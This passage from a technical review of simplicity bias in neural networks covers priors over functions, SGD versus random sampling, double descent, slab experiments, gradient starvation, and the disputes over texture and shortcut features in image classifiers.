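which is the same at every level. The balance is delicate, as the totals for slightly different preferences show:

| Probability of each function proportional to | Total at K = 10 | Total at K = 50 | Total at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−0.9K) | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2^(−K) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^(−1.1K) | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

In the experiment, the total was nearly flat at σ = 1. At σ = 8 it tilted heavily towards complex functions, even though the simplest functions were each still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

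Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network predicted much better than the σ = 8 network. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance.

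There is a confound here, because σ also sets the size of the weights at the start of training, and starting weights can affect what SGD finds, as Das and colleagues showed with photographs. The researchers' best answer to it is a prediction made without any training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 20 examples, that is 12% for a function wrong on a tenth of the inputs and one in a million for a function wrong on half of them. Multiplying this by the prior gives

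P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε_K)^m

where ε_K is the error of the best functions of complexity K. The second factor is the same for both networks, so any difference in the prediction comes from the prior. The formula reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks found, for three targets and various amounts of data.

The experimenters trained the networks with a variant of SGD, because plain SGD had failed to fit such functions in Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments. On photographs and handwritten digits, where nobody can do the full calculation, raising σ or adding layers also made predictions worse. The more strongly biased network's advantage shrank when the experimenters gave a quarter or half of the digits random labels, which makes the target more complex.

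### Does SGD add a bias of its own?

If the prior accounts for most of the bias, SGD may do little more than sample from it quickly. Researchers call a broad form of this idea the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it as the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volume of different regions of weight space is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces.

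Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case that the bias lies in the network itself, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They used SGD to train a million networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. They then drew a million sets of answers from a Gaussian process, which describes what an infinitely wide network with random weights would compute, given that it fits the training data. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, only 913 appeared in both samples, and these made up 97.7% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Gaussian process sample.

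The answers overlap partly because both methods got about 98 of the 100 images right, so they could not differ much. A more telling similarity is that the two methods usually gave the same set of answers probabilities within a factor of ten of each other.

A direct test would draw random weights for an ordinary network until one setting fits all the training data, a method known as "guess and check". For realistic datasets this is hopeless, and a bound in Valle Pérez and colleagues' paper gives a sense of how hopeless. Let P be the probability that a random network gets all m training labels right, and let ε be the expected error on new data of the random networks that do. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

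−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The more likely random weights are to fit the data, the lower the bound on error. For 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, the bound for a convolutional network was 13.4%, and SGD's actual error was 2.3%. That bound implies that P, the probability that random weights fit the data, was around 10⁻⁶²⁰. Coin tosses would match all 10,000 labels with a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so the network's prior suits digits far better than chance, but P is still too small for random sampling to find a fit in practice. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. Applying the bound to SGD also assumes that SGD draws from the prior, which is the point in dispute.

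Guess and check is feasible with very few examples. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks by guess and check and 2,000 by SGD, all with perfect training accuracy. They were re-examining a study by Chiang and colleagues, who had found the two methods similar and concluded that SGD's own bias is secondary.

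| Method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights as in Chiang and colleagues' study | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from large weights. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every training image is on the right side of the boundary, and learning practically stops there. With standard starting weights, SGD goes on to move the boundary further from the training images. Weight size doesn't affect random sampling, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not the chosen class.

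Choosing uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training examples would score about 50%. The architecture therefore accounts for most of the improvement over chance in this test, and SGD removes almost four-fifths of the remaining errors. Mingard, Rees and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks generalize at all from the "second-order" question of how to improve them, and accept that SGD may matter for the second. With 16 examples, SGD has a larger effect than the term "second-order" suggests.

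In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the results conflicted because the studies used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues had used far more in a simulation study, and found that typical well-fitting networks often predict as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. To cover the dataset sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy.

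Their program flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is, and becomes less likely to accept a step into a combination it has visited often. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative sizes of the combinations. The program can therefore measure regions that random draws would never reach.

They did this for three architectures, two ten-class image datasets, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. That reconciles the earlier findings reasonably well, though 600 images is a small dataset. Some of the narrowing would happen with any two methods that have a sensible prior, because each new example rules out more functions that predict badly and leaves SGD less to improve.

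The network's width and depth matter too. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helped SGD but did little for random sampling, and that adding layers hurt both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a full network. They proved that random sampling in this model gets worse with width and better with depth. Because the two studies found opposite effects of depth, neither result can be assumed to hold for networks in general.

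### Tasks that need a different bias

If much of the bias comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change the bias. In a 2024 study cited by Pakman and colleagues, Damien Teney and others found that the great majority of random weight settings give functions of one characteristic complexity, which is often low. That work led to Teney and colleagues' 2025 experiments with redesigned activation functions. Each function consists of about 50 points joined by straight lines, and a second training loop moves the points to reduce the error on held-out examples. To measure the complexity of a trained network, they move in a straight line from one training example to another and add up all the changes in the output, upward and downward. A network whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one whose output rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises to 1 again scores 3.

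The redesigned functions brought almost no gain in image classification. A search that started from the ReLU ended close to the GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. A search that started from a flat line found wave-like functions that worked about as well. The ReLU is therefore close to one good solution for classifying images, but other good solutions exist.

The redesigned functions did help when networks had to give a digit's value as a number, but accuracies on that task ran from roughly 45% to 75%, compared with roughly 94% to 97% for ordinary classification. More complex networks were more accurate on the number task, whereas classification showed no such pattern. The number task is artificial for some of the other image collections, because the numbering of classes such as "ship" and "truck" is arbitrary. A network then has to jump between unrelated values, which a preference for smooth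 functions makes harder.

In spreadsheet-like data, a more practical example, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On the 16 datasets of this kind, replacing the ReLU with tanh(αx) and tuning the single number α was enough for networks to match decision trees. Multiplying the input to tanh by α has the same effect on a random network as multiplying its weights by α. Mingard, Rees and colleagues had made predictions about digits and photographs worse by increasing the size of the weights, but tuning the same property improved predictions on these datasets.

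The best complexity also varied among the 16 datasets. Learning a separate function for each column worked best overall and sometimes beat the trees. Choosing the function required held-out data, so these gains show that a better bias exists for such tasks, but they don't show that we can know it in advance.

### Double descent

A network can be able to compute almost any of 2¹²⁸ functions and still predict well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good prediction requires a restricted model. Double descent also challenges this idea, and it occurs even with polynomials. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it by fitting polynomials to data generated from a cubic curve. The prediction error is low at degree 3, high at degree 20 and low again at degree 1,000.

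When a model has exactly as many weights as there are training examples, usually only one setting of the weights fits them all, including their noise, and those weights can be extreme. The second improvement comes when the model has more weights than examples, because infinitely many settings then fit and training can reach one with moderate weights.

In the smallest possible case, the true answer is the value of feature 1, and there is one training example, whose first feature is 0.1. Noise of 0.5 raises its label to 0.6. A model with one weight must set w₁ = 6 to fit it. For a new case with a first feature of 1, the model predicts 6 when the right answer is 1.

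If we now add a second, irrelevant feature with the value 1 in the training example, any weights with 0.1w₁ + w₂ = 0.6 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares, w₁ ≈ 0.06 and w₂ ≈ 0.59. If both features of the new case are 1, the prediction is 0.65. If the second is −1, the prediction is −0.53. Both predictions are poor, but they are much closer to 1 than 6 is. The irrelevant feature helps because the model can now fit the noise without a very large weight.

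In this example, adding irrelevant features improves prediction, but that doesn't mean they are generally useful. A well-chosen penalty on large weights would fix the one-weight model directly. Ridge regression with a strength of 0.05 gives w₁ = 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1² + 0.05) = 1, the correct value. The peak in the middle of double descent occurs largely because the model fits noisy data perfectly with nothing to keep the weights moderate.

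Mingard, Rees and colleagues note that double descent also appears in Gaussian processes and other kernel methods. Any explanation that relies on a special property of SGD is therefore too narrow.

### Soft and hard bias

Dubova and 14 co-authors, including Gigerenzer, accept that very flexible models can have both low bias and low variance, and can extract reliable information even from few observations. Gigerenzer's involvement makes the paper's conclusions notable in the less-is-more debate. They also suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process instead of the model alone, because a fitting method such as gradient descent adds unstated constraints.

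A hard bias excludes complex functions altogether, as fitting only straight lines does. A soft bias, like Wilson's penalty or the moderate priors between tallying and regression, allows them but requires more evidence. Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared the two by adding a hard limit to a soft preference. They trained learners on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity.

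All the learners did best when the cap equalled the complexity of the target. With a lower cap, they typically couldn't fit the training data. With a higher cap, error rose linearly for the learner with no preference among functions but changed little for the σ = 1 network. A standard bound explains the linear rise. Its main term is the logarithm of the number of allowed functions, divided by the number of examples. There are about 2^K functions up to complexity K, so each extra bit adds ln 2 / 100, or 0.7 percentage points.

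Allowing fewer functions improves prediction for the learner with no preference, much as a low degree helps an unpenalized polynomial. The σ = 1 network gains almost nothing from the same restriction, because its prior already makes it unlikely to learn a needlessly complex function. Leaving it unrestricted also avoids the risk of setting the cap too low. The network therefore doesn't need to be restricted, but it does need a suitable preference, since the σ = 8 network was just as flexible and predicted much worse.

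Dubova and colleagues still see good uses for simple models. They write that there is little evidence that complex models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting who will reoffend or how the lives of disadvantaged families will turn out. They also describe fitting a complex model first and then compressing it into a simple one. Simple models made this way can match the complex model's accuracy. Simple models trained directly capture less of the data's structure, so a simple model can be good enough to use even when training one directly is a poor way to learn.

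They leave open how well very flexible models generalize to entirely new settings. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, offers a small test from particle physics, in which networks learn to distinguish sprays of particles produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. The laws of physics look the same to observers moving at different constant speeds, but detectors disturb this symmetry, so building it rigidly into a network would be wrong. Glowacki instead trained three networks with a penalty for answers that change with the observer's speed, and three without it.

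The penalty barely changed accuracy on ordinary test data (94.0% against 94.2%). When Z bosons replaced the W bosons, the penalized networks scored 78.4% and the others 76.6%, a gap no larger than the spread between the penalized runs. With top quarks, which behave quite differently, the AUROC was 0.53 with the penalty and 0.42 without. Guessing scores 0.5, so the penalty kept the networks from being systematically wrong, but they did little better than chance. Glowacki didn't train a network with the symmetry built in, so the results can't show whether a soft bias like this penalty copes better with new conditions than a hard one.

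## Slab data and stacked images: networks that ignore better features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets on which networks stay biased towards simplicity even though the data clearly favour a more complex function. A soft bias should give way in such cases. Each data set contains several features that predict the label, and because the researchers constructed every feature, they could check which ones a trained network uses.

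### Slabs and the shuffling test

Each feature in the artificial data is a single number. For the linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates the classes. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the number line. A 3-slab has negative examples in the middle and positive ones on both sides, so separating them takes two thresholds. A 5-slab takes four and a 7-slab takes six. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows.

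A typical data set has 50,000 examples, with one linear feature and 49 slab features, and each feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers rotate the data, so each input to the network is a mixture of all the features.

Researchers test whether a trained network uses a feature by shuffling it, which means replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended entirely on that feature. If neither the accuracy nor the network's outputs change, the network ignores it.

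Shuffling the linear feature reduced every type of network tested to guessing. Shuffling all the slabs at once changed nothing, including how confident the networks were. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the one linear feature when the data contained 249 slabs.

Without the linear feature, the same networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. When the data contained one 5-slab and many 7-slabs, networks relied on the 5-slab alone, although they ignored 5-slabs that came with a linear feature. A feature's complexity relative to the other available features therefore affects whether networks use it.

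Shah and colleagues also varied the activation function, the optimizer, the penalty on large weights and the size of the starting weights, but none of these changes had an effect. Starting from a network already trained on slabs helped somewhat. After more training, the network still used the slabs but had also begun to use the linear feature.

They repeated the test with images, placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images almost perfectly using only the digits, and shuffling the photographs made no difference. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

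Ignoring the photographs doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the digits always predict the correct label, but it makes the network easy to fool. An attacker would have to change many features at once to fool a network that combined them. Adding one small pattern to every image was enough to ruin this network's predictions, and 99.3% of the change was to the digits.

### A worse feature wins

In the experiment most important for the comparison with less-is-more, the researchers made the simple feature less reliable than the others. For a tenth of the examples, they drew the linear feature at random between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of class. Half of those values have the wrong sign, so the linear feature predicts the class correctly at most 95% of the time. The 49 other features were 7-slabs, each of which predicted the class perfectly.

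Six networks of different sizes were trained on 40,000 of these examples, each with 180 combinations of training settings. The best versions classified between 94.0% and 94.9% of new examples correctly, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. With the linear feature removed, the same networks learned the slabs and reached about 100% accuracy.

The degree-2 temperature curve predicted well because ignoring the higher powers reduced its variance. Here there was almost no variance to reduce, since networks that had only the slabs made almost no errors on new data after training on the same number of examples. Ignoring the slabs lowered accuracy by five percentage points without any compensating benefit, which is the opposite of a less-is-more effect. Take-the-best, which starts with the most valid cue, would have started with a slab.

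The networks also overfit. The linear feature misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, so it would give a training accuracy of about 95% on its own, but the networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9%. They probably memorized most of the exceptions by using the slab inputs to recognize individual examples, even though a rule that covered all of them was available.

The comparison could come out differently with much less data. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues deliberately used a small sample, and networks trained only on 5-slabs got about 75% of new cases right. They didn't compare this with a simple feature that is right 95% of the time, but such a feature would be the better choice there, and ignoring the slabs might then be a real less-is-more effect.

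### Why the slab weights barely move

Shah and colleagues also prove that simplicity bias occurs in a simplified case. The label y is +1 or −1, and the first input equals y. The second input is a 3-slab, which is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. All other inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and small random starting weights.

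According to the theorem, the network soon classifies nearly all new examples correctly. By then, its weights on the slab have hardly changed since the start, and its weights on the linear input are larger by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

The network ignores the slab because the slab's effects on the gradient nearly cancel out. Gradient descent changes a unit's weight on an input according to the average of label × input over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear input, this product is always 1. For the slab, it is +1 for half of the positive examples, −1 for the other half and 0 for the negative ones, so the average is close to zero. A unit's weight on the slab moves further from zero only if it is already nonzero, because positive examples on one side of the slab then activate the unit more often than those on the other.

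With 10,000 inputs, a typical unit's slab weight starts so small that the first gradient update to its linear weight is about 250 times as large as the update to its slab weight. The slab weight grows in proportion to its current size, like the components of a linear network near a saddle point, while the linear weight grows at full speed from the first step. The theorem uses a loss that becomes zero once an example is classified correctly by a set margin, and the linear feature brings the examples close to that margin before the slab weights grow much.

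### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers use a different loss, cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. For two classes it is

L = log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = y · f(x)

where the margin m is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The derivative of L with respect to m has the size

1 / (1 + e^m)

and this factor multiplies everything the example contributes to the gradient. It is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once a simple feature has given an example a margin of 5, the example has almost no influence on the weights of any other feature.

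*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a study of how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They prove that, for a network with a fixed kernel, a weight penalty and two coupled features of different strength, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

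A linear model with two features shows the size of the effect. The sign of each feature always matches the label, but the first feature is five times as large as the second. By the time the total margin reaches 5, the second feature has contributed only 0.19. A model trained on the second feature alone for the same length of time would have reached a margin of 1.65.

Very small changes in the data can trigger starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on two interlocking groups of points, and it separated them with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only one coordinate.

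They suggest that starvation may also be useful. If the strongest features predict equally well on new data, never learning the weaker ones could protect the network from overfitting. That would be a less-is-more effect, but their experiments don't support it. With a penalty they designed to counteract starvation (described below), accuracy on ordinary test images changed from 92.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.2% to 70.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. If starvation had been preventing much overfitting, accuracy should have fallen.

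### Unused features and missing features

A network can compute a feature internally without using it in its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such features in networks trained on stacked images, varying how often the digit matched the class. When it always matched, the networks misclassified every image in their worst-performing group, in which the digit and photograph disagreed. When it matched in 99% or 95% of cases, the networks learned the photographs well enough that a new linear classifier, trained on their last layer of features, could identify the photographs almost as accurately as a network trained only on photographs.

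The cross-entropy loss helps explain why a few mismatched images make such a difference. Suppose the digit is right for a fraction q of the images and the network uses only the digit. Its margin settles at log(q/(1 − q)), because greater confidence would cost more on the mismatched images than it gained on the rest. The gradient factor is then 1 − q for matched images and q for mismatched ones, so its average is

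q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.095 for q = 0.95 and 0.020 for q = 0.99, so learning from the photographs slows down but continues. With q = 1, the factor keeps falling towards zero.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) similarly reports that networks learn the harder feature if the easier one does not perfectly predict the label, and that they learn it more slowly when the other feature is easier.

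This account doesn't easily explain the slab networks, because their linear feature was also right only 95% of the time. One difference is that a mismatched digit is clearly wrong, while the exceptions in the slab data have linear values close to zero. These exceptions keep a gradient factor of about 0.5, but there are only about 4,000 of them, and their gradients also disappear once the network has memorized them. Another difference is that Shah and colleagues shuffled features and observed the outputs, but didn't check whether the slabs could be recovered from the hidden layers.

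If information about the photographs reaches the last layer, retraining that layer is a remedy that takes little computation. It needs a small set of examples in which the digit doesn't predict the label. It works less well if the digit always predicted the label in training. In one such test, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that retraining raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well below the 87.8% of a baseline network. Tsoy and Konstantinov found with stacked images that longer training doesn't recover the missing information either.

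### Dependence on a few directions

Counting linear pieces requires knowing the features beforehand. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that doesn't require this. A network is simplicity-biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space and a second network can still predict well after those directions are removed from the data.

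Their theorem covers many more data sets than the 3-slab theorem. It requires the features to be independent within each class, and exactly one of them must let a single threshold separate the classes by a wide enough gap. They prove that if training an extremely wide network with one hidden layer converges under certain technical conditions, the trained network depends only on that feature, however many others there are.

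Such a network is easy to fool even though it has the largest possible margin for the size of its weights. That margin measures the network's output, so a small change to an input can still change the answer.

Morwani and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet to convert real images into 2,048 numbers each, and trained a small network on those numbers. They then combined one image's components along a few directions in this 2,048-dimensional space with the rest of another image's components.

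| Data | Directions kept together | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with all other directions swapped | Accuracy with these directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ImageNet subset), 2 classes | 1 | 93% | 90% | 50% |
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 10 | 80% | 76% | 9% |
| Water birds and land birds | 3 | 92% | 91% | 63% |
| Stacked digits and photographs | 1 | 100% | 94% | 55% |

On two-class Imagenette and the stacked images, one direction out of 2,048 nearly determines the network's answer, but this is weaker evidence of ignored features than it seems. Every linear two-class classifier depends on one direction, its weighted sum, even if the sum includes all 2,048 numbers. Tallying also depends on one direction, the difference between two totals, although it uses every cue. The second half of the definition therefore provides the more important evidence. A second network predicted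 well with that direction removed, so the first had left useful information unused, though some of that information may have duplicated what it already had.

### Attempts at a remedy

Two common ways of making networks more reliable did little to fix the problem. The first is an ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks. When the data contained only 5-slabs and the samples were small, different networks learned different slabs, and combining ten of them raised accuracy by about 20%. But when Shah and colleagues added a linear feature that was right 75% of the time to a set of perfect 7-slabs, every network used the linear feature. The networks all made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%.

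The second is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. On stacked images it raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to 98% or more, but the networks still ignored the photographs. (The paper labels these results as accuracy with the photographs shuffled, but values near 50% make sense only if the digits were shuffled instead.) In a test with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, the networks became more robust by combining several 5-slabs. When the attacks were too strong for a network using only 5-slabs to resist, training failed altogether, although a network using all 20 features could have resisted them.

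Pezeshki and colleagues act on the loss instead. Their method, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on weights with a penalty on the network's output:

L = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) · m²

With λ = 0.1, the loss for an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, so the network can't keep reducing it by becoming more confident in the simple feature. Other features remain useful for examples whose margin is still too small.

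They tried a version of this on celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Relying on the correlation between hair colour and gender had helped on average, so removing that reliance lowers average accuracy when the correlation still holds. The method also required tuning four settings for this task.

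Changing the optimizer might also help. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied data resembling a linear feature paired with a 3-slab, but with overlapping clusters. They prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent one that uses both features. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the bent boundary makes fewer errors on new data. The simplified Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so the slab's weak gradient is no longer a disadvantage.

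Shah and colleagues found no benefit from Adam, possibly because they rotated their data. Adam gives each weight its own step size, which can strengthen a neglected feature if that feature has its own input. After a random rotation, every input mixes all the features, so separate step sizes no longer favour the slabs.

Other methods prevent networks from reusing what earlier ones learned. Morwani and colleagues removed the first network's main directions from the data, then trained a second network on what remained. On two-class Imagenette, the overlap in the two networks' mistakes was 79%, compared with 96% for a pair trained independently. Averaging the first and second networks' outputs also made predictions more robust to random noise.

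In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) proposes a generic solution to simplicity bias and knows of no earlier one. After each round of training, Yunis records the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and trains a new network that can't use them. On stacked images, later networks did learn from the photographs. They still fit the training data almost perfectly, but their errors on held-out images increased.

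That increase came when blocking the digits' directions pushed the networks from a feature that is always right towards one that allows about 95% accuracy. It doesn't show that more information made predictions worse, because a network that used both features could have kept the digits' accuracy. On larger image networks, ensembles built with this method were no better than ordinary ones. Penalizing networks for having similar internal features worked better for images, but not for language models.

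### Artificial data

Morwani and colleagues call the data sets behind the earlier theory very specialized. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) objects that previous measures of simplicity bias depend on carefully controlled data, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, adds that the number of linear pieces is hard to determine outside toy examples. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions apply more widely. Still, controlled data have a clear benefit, because we can show that a network ignored a better feature only if we know that the feature was there and that the network could have learned it.

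A more specific concern is that slabs are unusually hard for gradient descent to detect. Their values are symmetric around zero in both classes, so a linear classifier learns nothing from them. A linear classifier usually has some success with real complex features, such as CIFAR-10's animals and objects, and a network can gradually improve on that. The finding that networks use a less accurate feature when a better one is available comes only from slab data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images where the simple feature was a digit that matched the label only 95% of the time, the networks learned the photographs too.

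## Backgrounds and textures: easy features against predictive ones

The best-known cases of networks relying on the wrong feature come from photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. They used a program to paint the texture of one picture onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin onto a cat. When people named one of the two categories in such an image, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN.

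The photographs of water birds and land birds come from Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of water birds have water behind them and 95% of land birds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of new images correctly when the mix of birds and backgrounds stayed the same, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

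### Stopping early on Waterbirds

Stopping early kept out the noise with noisy digits, but it had the opposite of the desired effect on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that minimizes the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. This method requires knowing each training image's group.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
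| Ordinary, to the end | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group, to the end | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A classifier that identified the background perfectly and ignored the bird would score 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. The ordinary network came close to these scores when its training was stopped early. Its average was also lower than the fully trained network's, so ignoring the bird brought no benefit even when backgrounds and birds were correlated as usual.

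The same restrictions helped once the loss put more weight on the rare groups. A network trained to the end can memorize the 56 water birds on land, and both methods reached 100% accuracy on the worst group's training images. A restricted network can't memorize everything, so the loss determines which errors remain, and ordinary training leaves them in the smallest groups.

### The dispute over texture

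Texture is a good cue on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline. The networks' top five guesses, out of 1,000 classes, still included the correct one for 70.0% of images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, classified by shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture indicated different classes. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this.

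Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the conflict images for spreading the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so that it covers a much larger area than the object. The human volunteers also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80%. When they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The same architecture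 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% on the shuffled images. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial edges.

In other fields, networks with the same architecture relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images. This fits Gigerenzer and Brighton's point that a cue's usefulness depends on the environment.

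Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find fault with both tests. Many of the original conflict images are hard to recognize. When any ImageNet class was allowed as an answer, CNNs recognized the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score doesn't reflect this low accuracy, because a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues also argue that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for fine-grained texture.

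More recent studies with conflict images still find the preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks rely mostly on texture and that guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) finds that the wording of a prompt can shift models that handle both images and text towards either shape or texture with little effect on accuracy, which implies that these models represent both.

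The 2018 result reliably describes which features CNNs use when texture fills the picture, but it is much weaker evidence about which features they need in ordinary photographs.

### Separating predictivity from availability

Burgert's objection about area is about availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. In photographs, availability is confounded with predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right answer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data in which they could set the two separately.

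Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on yμ with standard deviation 1. A larger μ puts the classes further apart, so the feature's sign matches the label more often. A core feature with μ = 1.28 matches 90% of the time, and a shortcut with μ = 1.04 matches 85% of the time.

The network sees only a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two features:

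x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random unit vectors, and α_c and α_s set each feature's availability. Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 90%, gave the shortcut equal or lower predictivity, and made α_s up to 64 times as large as α_c. Increasing α_s makes the shortcut vary more in the input without making it more predictive.

To measure which feature a network uses, they fed it n = 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c and recorded its answers ŷ, coded as 1 or 0:

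reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is then

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The subtraction is necessary because even an optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. In these data, the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature, for a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and a bias of 0.67. A positive bias therefore means that the network overuses the shortcut, though the core feature may still have more influence.

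The optimal weight on the shortcut can also be zero, which happens when the shortcut is right about 78% of the time. It is then much better than guessing but adds no information beyond the core feature, so ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### What increases the bias

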